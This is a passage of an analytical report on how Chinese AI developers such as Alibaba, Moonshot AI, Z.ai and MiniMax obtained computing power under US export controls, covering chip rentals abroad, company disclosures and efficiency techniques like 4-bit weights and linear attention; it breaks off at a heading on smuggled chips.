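Alibaba's models are getting larger. Qwen4-Max, released in September 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, they would fill the memory of 25 H20s, leaving no room for users' conversations. The same month, Wu announced plans for a model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters (Reuters, *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters*, 2026). Storing one copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take 105 H20s. Alibaba also set a target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity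 worldwide by 2032 (China Daily, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*, 2026), though Wu warned in November that changes in computing policy might force the company to scale back its long-term plans.

### Nvidia chips in Malaysia

Alibaba also gained access to Nvidia chips outside China. The 2023 licence requirement for sales to its foreign subsidiaries did not cover chips they rented from other companies. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government has since blacklisted because of the risk that its chips would end up in China.

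*Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the arrangement between the two companies, based on reporting by The New York Times. Alibaba would promise to be a customer. Megaspeed used the promise to raise money, bought Nvidia chips and put them in other companies' data centres, where Alibaba and its customers could use them remotely. Five people told the Times that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor built by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

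YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). The denial does not rule out that Alibaba used chips remotely, because renting chips abroad could be legal.

Company records support part of the account. Cheong and Liang (2026) found in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment in June 2024 to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex would have a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. A customer that had paid large sums in advance would want such protection.

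Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed records that list refundable deposits from Apex, including $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). The two deposits may overlap because both entries amend the same agreement.

Two of Apex's other agreements closely match equipment that Speedmatrix ordered from an American supplier. One covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200s. The other adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That is exactly the capacity of 249 standard Nvidia racks of 72 Blackwell chips, each of which runs at 180 petaflops in 16-bit calculations. Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, at a price that also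 suggests each module was a full rack.

| Apex's agreement with Megaspeed | Matching order by Speedmatrix | Implied number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2,248 modules, $445 million | 2,248 H200 servers, $547 million | 17,984 H200s | 18,000 |
| 44,820 petaflops, $1.1 billion | 249 GB300 modules, $804 million | 17,928 B300s | 41,000 |

The figures in the last two columns are based on eight chips per H200 server and 72 per GB300 module, with the chips compared by their 8-bit speed. If the matches are right and Megaspeed delivered everything, these two agreements gave Alibaba access to about 59,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the stock Liang described for all of DeepSeek. But Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed obtained any export licences it needed.

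It is also unclear how much of this capacity the Qwen team used. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing two people, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. The report does not link a particular Qwen model to the Johor site, and chips running there for Alibaba could equally have served its cloud customers.

Alibaba also opened two data centres of its own in Johor in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026), and a third in November. ServerNews' *Alibaba Launches Its Sixth Data Centre in Malaysia* (2026) links the expansion to a plan to replace foreign AI chips. The licence requirement still applied in buildings Alibaba owned, so the company had a strong reason to use its own chips there.

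### Why money did not end the shortage

American rules and Beijing's import restrictions limited how many H200s Alibaba could buy, and its own chip designers could not yet make up the shortfall. The shortfall is hard to explain by a lack of money alone. Even at the black-market price of late October 2026, the roughly 10,000 H200s that several large internet companies had each reportedly obtained would cost about 7.5 billion yuan, or 15% of Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter, so Alibaba could have paid for many more.

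But American companies also spend much more. In the September quarter of 2025, the last reported before Lin spoke, Alibaba's capital spending was 31.5 billion yuan, or about $4.4 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $24 billion, more than five times as much. That gap is still smaller than the tenfold one at the bottom of Lin's range. The comparison is rough, because one quarter's spending is a poor measure of the chips a company already has. It also understates the effect of the controls, because Alibaba would probably have spent more if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

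Alibaba's own priorities also affect how many chips its researchers get. Wu expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years, and every chip given to researchers means lost cloud revenue. Without the controls, Alibaba could buy more and better chips, but its managers would still decide how many went to the Qwen team. Cloud sales are growing so fast that customers might well get most of them.

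## Moonshot AI's Kimi: training on rented chips abroad

Unlike Alibaba, Moonshot AI has no large cloud business or chip-design subsidiary, so it depends heavily on hardware that other companies own. In mid-July 2026 the start-up released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within days a White House official accused it of using restricted Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand. Using chips there may have been legal, because until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that exporters needed a licence to sell them.

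### How renting worked

The controls applied to the export of a chip, so they depended on where it went and who received it. An exporter could generally ship Nvidia's best chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia or Thailand without a licence if neither the company nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. The company installed the chips and sold time on them. An engineer in Beijing could then log in, upload code and training data, run the job and download the finished weights.

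Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, summarized the rules in an AFP article carried by China Money Network: "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." This is slightly too simple, because the restrictions also depended on the nationality of the buyer's parent company, though not on that of the buyer's customers.

Chinese companies could legally rent chips even inside the United States, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. A sale to an American data centre is not an export, so BIS had little power over who used the chips there. It could have attached conditions to export licences for data centres abroad, but Tan writes that it had not used this power. He thinks Chinese companies mostly chose other countries because American intelligence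 agencies can more easily watch activity on American soil.

| How a Chinese developer gets the computing power | Owner of the chips | Licence needed to supply the chips before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips for a data centre in China | The developer | Yes, since October 2022 |
| Rents from a Chinese cloud company in China | The cloud company | Yes, since October 2022 |
| Buys chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia | The subsidiary | Yes, since November 2023 |
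| Rents from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | The Malaysian company | Generally no |
| Rents from an American company in the United States | The American company | No |

### Buying through a subsidiary

Renting chips in Malaysia can look the same from outside as buying them through a Malaysian subsidiary, because the chips may sit in the same building and the same engineers may log in from China. The only difference is who owns them, and in 2025 some sellers apparently came to believe that ownership no longer mattered.

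The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into the same section of the regulations as its new worldwide requirement. When the Trump administration decided not to enforce the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether the older one still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the older requirement had applied all along. Data centres that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice.

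A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through this gap in about a year (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it, because the Commerce Department had already told the company about the requirement in a letter. If both are right, most of the chips must have reached the subsidiaries through server makers and resellers, or come from other chip companies. The figure comes from one anonymous source, and nobody has published a count.

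### How much computing power Chinese companies rented

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Kok and colleagues, who report the figure, do not explain how she reached it.

The Institute for Progress's projection covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews, which summarises a South China Morning Post article on the study. The total was 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. The institute expected Chinese companies to be able to rent one million abroad at the end of the year, which would be about 22% of that total, somewhat less than Wang's estimate. Without new rules, it expected the rented part to reach 2.8 million at the end of 2027, or 32% of 8.8 million. It also expected American-designed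 chips to supply about 65% of the 2027 total, so Chinese companies would be renting about half of the American computing power they used.

The rental market was large enough to make the institute's figure of one million H100-equivalents possible, though this does not confirm it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the computing power set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about nine million for rent, so one million would be about a ninth of the market. Estimates of China's total compute vary so much that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a scheme requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

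Press reports account for only a small part of the million. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. These deals amount to about 39,000 H100-equivalents, and the 59,000 implied by Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed bring the total to just under 100,000. ByteDance probably makes up much of the rest, since TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes a large deployment in Malaysia that appeared to comply with the rules.

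The practice grew partly because of earlier American restrictions. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that people with direct knowledge said companies had been steadily moving training abroad since April 2025, when Washington imposed the H20 licence requirement. A Chinese developer that lost access to H20s at home could rent much faster chips in Singapore or Malaysia.

### Moonshot's chips before Kimi K3

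Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, a model it released in July 2025, identifies the training hardware as H800s, the chips that DeepSeek used for V3. K2 has just over a trillion parameters, uses about 32 billion of them on each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives the computation as:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a tenth less than for V3. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 2,048 H800s would have finished in seven weeks. Moonshot did not state how many chips it used, but its engineers designed the training to run on any multiple of 32 machines (256 chips) so that it could continue when the number of available chips changed. This is useful for a company that cannot count on a fixed supply.

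Moonshot's staff also described the shortage directly in a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2025. They wrote that they trained on H800s, which were not as good as the best chips in the United States, and that American companies also had more chips. Their remark is less detailed than Liang Wenfeng's account of DeepSeek, but they made it openly and were not asking investors for money.

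In April 2026, a Brookings researcher told a US House committee that export controls and a lack of capital both limited Chinese start-ups' access to compute (Chan 2026). Moonshot would have had fewer chips than Google or OpenAI even without the controls, but the controls made the chips it could afford harder to get and more expensive.

### The accusation about Thailand

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had bought servers containing GB300s, a type of Blackwell system, and used others in Thailand, probably for training. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

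Kratsios presented the conduct as a breach of export rules, but he was making two different claims. Selling GB300 servers to Moonshot would have required a licence, wherever the servers were located. If Moonshot only rented them from a Thai company that had obtained them legally, it was doing what Tencent did in Japan. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* draws the same distinction.

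Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells. The outlet treats this as confirming part of the accusation in Kratsios's post, but the sources' account does not establish where the chips were or who owned them. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that BIS had opened a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. By August the agency was also mapping how those companies legally rented chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

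Bloomberg later found documents about Blackwell chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes an August contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company whose website presents it as a drone distributor. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and used them and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

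Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The change is suspicious, but it could also mean someone had used the company's name to get a loan. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had an export licence for the servers.

If the contract is real, the buyer agreed to pay about $253,000 per chip, at eight chips per server, compared with $80,000 in Tencent's Japanese deal. The two contracts may run for different periods, but Bloomberg also puts the price at roughly 350% above the American rate. A company with easy access to chips abroad would have little reason to pay so much for 256 of them in Qingyang.

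### Too few chips to serve Kimi K3

Moonshot's shortage was easiest to see after K3 came out. Tom's Hardware reports that the company quickly ran out of capacity to run the model and put new subscriptions on a waiting list. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20s for each system that runs K3. The company released the weights in late July, which let other providers serve the model and probably eased the shortage for users.

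Moonshot then looked for capacity in Europe. It approached smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, according to Hess (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted chips for serving models but also asked about training clusters.

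By then renting was becoming harder. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Other Chinese companies were also hurrying to rent chips because they feared the scandal over Jensen Huang would lead to tighter rules, three people told Reuters (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026).

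### What 4-bit weights save

Moonshot has designed its recent models to need less memory, partly by storing the weights with fewer bits. Chan cites Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2 that uses a format called INT4. The format divides the weights into small groups, each with its own scale, and rounds every weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values. With a scale of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.037 becomes 4, which the chip reads back as 0.04.

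Rounding a finished model this coarsely can make it worse. Moonshot instead included the rounding in the later stages of training. The model makes its predictions with rounded weights while the training software applies corrections to a more precise copy, so the model learns to work despite the rounding errors.

K3 uses a related format, MXFP4, in which the 16 possible values are closer together near zero. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*, a technical description of the model, lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results. At 16 bits each, all 2.8 trillion parameters would occupy 5.6 terabytes and fill 59 H20s. At 4 bits they occupy about 1.4 terabytes, plus about 6% for the scales, and fit on 16 H20s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, and the other 48 leave room for users' conversations.

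The chips also have less to read for each new token. When memory speed is the limit, going from 8 bits to 4 can nearly double the speed of generating text for users and for attempts in reinforcement learning. The change helps much less with long prompts. H800s and H20s cannot multiply numbers directly in this 4-bit format, so they first convert the weights back to a longer format. Using 4 bits also doesn't shorten pretraining, which still needs the more precise weights.

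Blackwell chips support MXFP4 directly. Moonshot's move to this format is consistent with reports that it had Blackwells, but it is weak evidence, because many companies that download K3 have Blackwells and Moonshot may have chosen the format for them.

### What linear attention saves

The other method changes the attention layers. An ordinary attention layer compares each new token with a stored entry for every earlier token, so doubling the length of a conversation doubles both the number of stored entries and the attention computation for each new token.

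In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Moonshot's researchers replaced most of these layers with a type they call Kimi Delta Attention. Each part of such a layer keeps a single table of fixed size, S, and updates it after every token:

Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here v is the information from the new token, and k is a label for finding it again. Diag(α) makes old information fade at a different rate in each row of the table. The bracket, in which I is the identity matrix, removes a share β of what the table already holds under the label k. The last term adds the same share of the new information. If β is 1, the new information completely replaces the old, and if β is 0, the layer writes nothing.

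The table does not grow, so the millionth token takes no more work than the tenth. But a fixed table cannot hold every detail of a long text, and the model may lose a name or number it needs much later. Moonshot therefore kept one ordinary attention layer for every three of the new type. The researchers found that a 48-billion-parameter test model with this hybrid design performed at least as well as one with ordinary attention after the same training. The hybrid also cut the stored record by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of one million tokens.

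According to NVIDIA, K3 has 69 of the new layers and 24 ordinary ones, so only about a quarter of its layers keep a growing record. If each ordinary layer stores as much per token as a layer of DeepSeek-V3, about 1.15 kilobytes, a conversation of the maximum length, 1,048,576 tokens, would need about 112 gigabytes with ordinary attention in all 93 layers. That is more than an H20 can hold. With only 24 ordinary layers, it would need about 29 gigabytes, plus a small amount for the fixed tables. The saving matters most for programming agents and other users that keep very long records. It is small in short conversations, where most of the data read is the model's parameters.

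Chan argues that Chinese developers pursue such methods largely out of necessity, though he notes that American companies are also moving to 4-bit formats. Both methods would save money however many chips a developer had. They reduce the number of chips Moonshot needs to serve each user, but they do not provide the computing power for a larger pretraining run.

### How a company with so few chips came to lead

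By December 2026, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the best open-weight model in the world. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was about three months behind the best public closed models. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that K3 had already drawn attention for coming close to leading American systems despite Moonshot's limited computing resources. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had more chips in China, or at least better-documented ones, did not make the leading model.

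Kratsios's explanation was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. He accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 this way to build K3. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence for this, and that researchers disagreed over whether Moonshot would have had enough time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, and pretraining a model of K3's size usually takes months, so Fable's outputs could have influenced only the later stages of training. Moonshot could have used older American models earlier.

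Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some stressed K3's technical innovations. The Institute for Progress considers distillation one of the main reasons Chinese developers have kept up. Chan agrees that it helps them but thinks it can improve a model only so much. Either way, distillation cannot replace the chips needed to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

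Moonshot may not have needed very many. Each of K3's expert layers has 896 experts, of which the model picks 16 for each token, and two more that process every token. If the experts are equal in size, K3 uses at least 56 billion parameters at a time. On 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pretraining would take:

6 × (56 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If B300s ran at the same share of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s did for V3, 2,000 of them could pretrain a model like K3 in about 12 weeks. The 256 chips in Qingyang would need 21 months, so they would be more useful for serving models or running experiments. By the same estimate, the 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech rented could have done the pretraining in about ten weeks. Tan writes that they were orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model, which may be true of the largest American models.

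A start-up could rent a cluster of that size abroad without owning any advanced chips in China. It would still have far fewer chips than its American rivals for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, which is consistent with the waiting list for K3. It would also struggle to train a much larger model. The Information reports that Moonshot was already discussing a significantly larger Kimi K4 and needed more advanced Nvidia chips to train it.

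In November 2026 Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia because of the new American rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At Tencent's price per chip, Moonshot could have rented about 1,900 chips with that money, roughly enough to repeat K3's pretraining in three months.

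## Z.ai and MiniMax: what two listed companies disclose about compute

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are private, so most of what outsiders know about their finances comes from leaks and press reports. Z.ai and MiniMax have had to publish regular accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The accounts give research budgets, cash reserves and some details of how each company obtains computing power, but they do not list the companies' chips.

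### Research budgets and losses

Z.ai's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its former legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its later figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax's revenue and losses come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Its research spending for 2024 comes from its prospectus, *Global Offering*, and the 2025 figure comes from a BriefGlance news summary, *MiniMax*.

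| Company and period | Revenue | Research and development | Adjusted loss | Research spending ÷ revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Z.ai, 2024 (million yuan) | 312 | 2,195 | 2,466 | 7.0 |
| Z.ai, 2025 (million yuan) | 724 | 3,180 | 3,182 | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2026 (million yuan) | 954 | 2,131 | 1,964 | 2.2 |
| MiniMax, 2024 (million dollars) | 31 | 189 | 244 | 6.2 |
| MiniMax, 2025 (million dollars) | 79 | 253 | 251 | 3.2 |
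| MiniMax, first half of 2026 (million dollars) | 117 | 297 | 293 | 2.5 |

The adjusted losses leave out listing costs, payments to staff in shares and changes in the book value of investors' holdings. Most of the $1.87 billion that MiniMax lost in 2025 on the standard measure came from a rise in the value of its preferred shares, which cost it no cash.

Compute is the largest part of both companies' research budgets. Z.ai's total employee pay in 2025, including shares, was 1,363 million yuan. Even if all of that counted as research spending, 57% of the research budget went on other things. MiniMax's total pay was $69 million in the first half of 2026, which by the same method leaves at least 77% of its research budget for other things. This non-pay spending also covers costs such as data, but MiniMax attributes most of the increase in its research spending to cloud services for training.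 Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) also singles out computing costs as a cause of Z.ai's losses.

These budgets are small by American standards. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. That was about 30 times what Z.ai spent in the same six months (about $220 million) and 54 times what MiniMax spent ($124 million). Export controls cannot explain most of this difference, because neither company could have paid for a research programme on OpenAI's scale.

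### Renting instead of owning

Both companies rent most of their computing power. In 2024 Z.ai mainly leased equipment, which counts as capital spending. In 2025 it switched to buying computing as a service, and its capital spending fell from 462 million yuan to 75 million. Before its listing, Z.ai warned investors that it depended on outside providers and that a disruption or a change in their prices could hurt its business.

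MiniMax owned almost no hardware at the end of 2025, when its property and equipment were worth $1.6 million. By June 2026 they were worth $75 million, and the category that includes advance payments had grown from $17 million to $266 million. MiniMax does not disclose in its accounts what it bought or paid for in advance. It may have been reserving computing capacity, which a company has more reason to do when capacity is scarce.

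MiniMax could have run roughly 26,000 H800s around the clock in the first half of 2026 if it spent $228 million of its research budget on compute and paid $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3. That is somewhat more than the 20,000 chips Liang Wenfeng described for DeepSeek in May. Rents were probably above $2 by 2026, so the real number was probably lower.

Z.ai's spending on compute seems to have grown much more slowly than its sales. The company reports that each yuan spent on compute, for training and serving models combined, brought in about 14 times as much revenue from its online services as a year earlier. That revenue grew 28-fold, so spending on compute roughly doubled.

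But Z.ai's cost of providing these online services rose from 29 million yuan in the first half of 2025, equivalent to 2% of its research budget, to about 620 million yuan a year later, equivalent to 29%. Like Alibaba, Z.ai increasingly had to divide its computing power between customers and researchers.

### What the Entity List added

On 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Z.ai and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply them with specified American goods, software or technology. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that American officials accused the company of working with China's military.

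The chip controls apply to every company in China, but only to products above certain technical thresholds. Z.ai's Entity List restrictions cover everything subject to American export regulations, however ordinary, and BIS refuses licences by default. The restrictions probably covered the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to other Chinese companies without a licence until April 2025. They do not stop Americans from buying Z.ai's services or downloading its models.

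A September 2025 rule would have applied such restrictions to any company at least half owned by one on the Entity List. BIS suspended the rule that November and, a year later, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Z.ai told investors that being placed on the Entity List had caused it no material harm because, from 2022 to mid-2025, it had not relied on any item subject to the American regulations. The claim is most plausible if it covers only what Z.ai acquired itself, since the companies that rented it computing power probably used Nvidia chips. A company on the Entity List can generally still rent time on chips that someone else owns, so the restrictions do much less harm to a company that rents computing power than to one that wants its own data centre. Z.ai's directors also expected no material harm in the near future, provided the restrictions did not expand.

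### GLM on Chinese chips

Z.ai has moved much of its serving to Chinese chips. In August 2026 it reported using more than 100,000 of them but didn't name the makers. It probably rents most of these too, because all its property and equipment at the end of 2025 was worth less than 7,000 yuan per chip. If four of the chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, the ratio Liang gave for Huawei's, together they do the work of about 25,000 Nvidia chips.

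Z.ai had already adapted GLM-5, its main model of early 2026, to run on Chinese hardware. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, was the first model it served under very heavy traffic using only Chinese chips. The model has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token.

The main difficulty was the chips' small, slow memory, especially with texts of up to a million tokens. Z.ai's engineers wrote software that does extra arithmetic to reduce how much data each chip has to read, and exchanges more data between chips so that each one has to store less. They also assigned image processing, prompt reading and text generation to different groups of chips. These changes tripled the speed of the service on the same hardware. For programming work, Z.ai says the cost per token is roughly the same as on common imported chips.

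There is much less evidence of training on Chinese chips. In January 2026 Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator much smaller than its main language models, which it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. In its results, Z.ai describes Chinese chips as a main source of computing for serving models but does not identify the chips that trained GLM-5.3-Flash. Pretraining that model on 30 trillion tokens took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, so about 2,000 H800s could have done it in under two months.

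Z.ai also got more out of its chips by changing how it connected them. It developed a network layout called ZCube with Tsinghua University and a networking company, and installed it in the cluster that ran GLM-5.1. *Conceded*, a May 2026 newsletter issue from China AI Dispatch, reports that the chips processed 15% more work, the network needed 33% fewer switches (the devices that direct data between machines), and the 99th-percentile wait for the first token of an answer fell by 40.6%.

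A 15% gain lets 10,000 chips do the work of 11,500, but Z.ai's token traffic grew more than 40-fold between January and late August 2026.

### Higher prices and limited subscriptions

Z.ai ran short of capacity within weeks of its listing. In January 2026 it cut daily sales of new subscriptions by 80% for its Coding Plan, a service for programmers, and blamed a shortage of computing power at busy times. In February it raised the plan's prices by 30% and ended discounts for new customers. The company attributed the price increase to its technology, not to a lack of capacity.

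Between the end of 2025 and the publication of its annual results, Z.ai also raised the price of API calls, the requests that customers' software sends to its models, by 83%. It wrote that demand still exceeded supply and described a "computing power panic". By late August, the average price had roughly doubled since the start of the year. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Z.ai and MiniMax raised API prices because of strong demand and limited computing capacity.

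Z.ai attributed the shortage to the sudden popularity of OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models carry out long tasks and consumes many tokens, and later to "persistent global supply constraints on compute". It did not blame export controls. The controls could have made the shortage worse in China, but a company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips might also have struggled to keep up with the growth in demand. Z.ai opened the Coding Plan to all users in August, so its capacity had probably improved by then.

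Z.ai reports that its cost of generating a token fell by 80% from the start of 2026, but this is hard to reconcile with its gross margin. If the drop had applied to all its traffic while prices doubled, the margin should have risen from 19% in 2025 to above 90%. It was only 24.6% in the first half of 2026. The savings may have come mostly after June, or they may apply only to the service on Chinese chips.

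MiniMax's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its services, fell from 34% in the second half of 2025 to 18% in the first half of 2026. The fall is also a sign of pressure. More expensive computing could explain it, but so could a shift towards less profitable products.

### What MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning cost

In June 2025 MiniMax published a paper on MiniMax-M1, an open-weight reasoning model. The company reported that the model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, which would have cost $534,700 to rent. That comes to about 258,000 chip-hours at $2.07 each. DeepSeek's R1 had taken about 147,000 chip-hours.

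M1 was cheaper to train partly because seven of every eight attention layers use linear attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. Most of Kimi K3's attention layers also use it. MiniMax calculated that M1 needs about a quarter of the computation R1 does to generate 100,000 tokens.

They also changed the training method. After the model has generated a batch of attempts, training software adjusts it several times using the same batch. For each token it calculates how much the model has changed since it wrote the attempt:

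r = probability of the token now ÷ probability when the model wrote it

Common methods stop learning from a token in a successful attempt once r, the token's new probability divided by its old one, passes a limit. This often affects rare words such as "wait" or "however", which tend to appear when a model reconsiders its reasoning. If the probability of "wait" rises from 1% to 3%, r is 3 and the method stops learning from that token. MiniMax's method, CISPO, keeps every token but caps r at the limit. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched a leading ByteDance method in half as many training steps.

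M1 solved 86% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with about 80% for DeepSeek's original R1 and 91% for its May 2025 update. A company with 512 chips could therefore complete the reinforcement learning for a strong reasoning model in mid-2025.

But the $534,700 covers only the reinforcement learning. Before that stage, MiniMax trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 uses 45.9 billion parameters on each token, so this training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, it would have taken 1.7 million H800-hours, more than six times as many as the reinforcement learning. The $534,700 also excludes the original pretraining, failed experiments and salaries. It is less than 0.5% of what MiniMax spent on research in those six months.

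M1 also does not show how much a larger run would have improved the model. Z.ai's experience suggests that more reinforcement learning still helped a year later. GLM-5.3 has the same design and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai spent a month training it further on long tasks. The share of programming tasks it completed in the company's own test rose by more than 50%.

Z.ai nevertheless expects pretraining to set the upper limit on a model's ability, and it is training a larger base model. It also says building realistic practice tasks is a growing bottleneck. That fits the doubts its founder Tang Jie expressed in January about how much adding compute alone would achieve.

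### Whether money or chips was the tighter limit

Before the listings, a lack of money limited Z.ai. In mid-2025 it had 2.55 billion yuan in cash and was using up about 327 million a month, so without new funds or bank loans the cash would have lasted less than eight months. Z.ai rented computing power instead of buying hardware, which makes sense in that position.

Z.ai's listing in January 2026 raised about 4.5 billion yuan before costs, and the company had another 5.2 billion yuan in unused bank credit. Together with the cash it held at the end of 2025, that would cover three years of losses at the rate of early 2026. But Z.ai was limiting subscriptions the month it listed, because its ability to serve customers was limited more by chips than by money, at least until the summer.

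3DTested's *Qwen boss says Chinese AI models have 'less than 20%' chance* argued at the time that share sales could pay for engineers and rented data centres but not create advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory. In June Z.ai planned to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, mainly to develop models. That sum would buy at most 20,000 H200s at the black-market price of late October 2026. At $35,000 each, it would buy more than 60,000, but Z.ai is very unlikely to be able to buy them legally because it is on the Entity List.

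MiniMax had more money from the start. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that the company expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion ($490 million) from its listing and planned to spend around 90% of it on research and development. In July 2026, MiniMax raised about $2 billion more from new shares and bonds, bringing its funds to about $3.3 billion. That would cover more than five years of losses at the early 2026 rate, but MiniMax must repay the bonds in 2027 if holders do not convert them into shares.

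MiniMax's $3.3 billion in cash could have paid for considerably more computing than the company used. The reported price rises suggest that it could not get enough computing quickly, but it has published much less about shortages than Z.ai has. Unrestricted access to chips would have helped MiniMax grow faster, but only up to a point, because all of its cash would have paid for about three months of OpenAI's research and development in early 2025.

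## Smuggled chips

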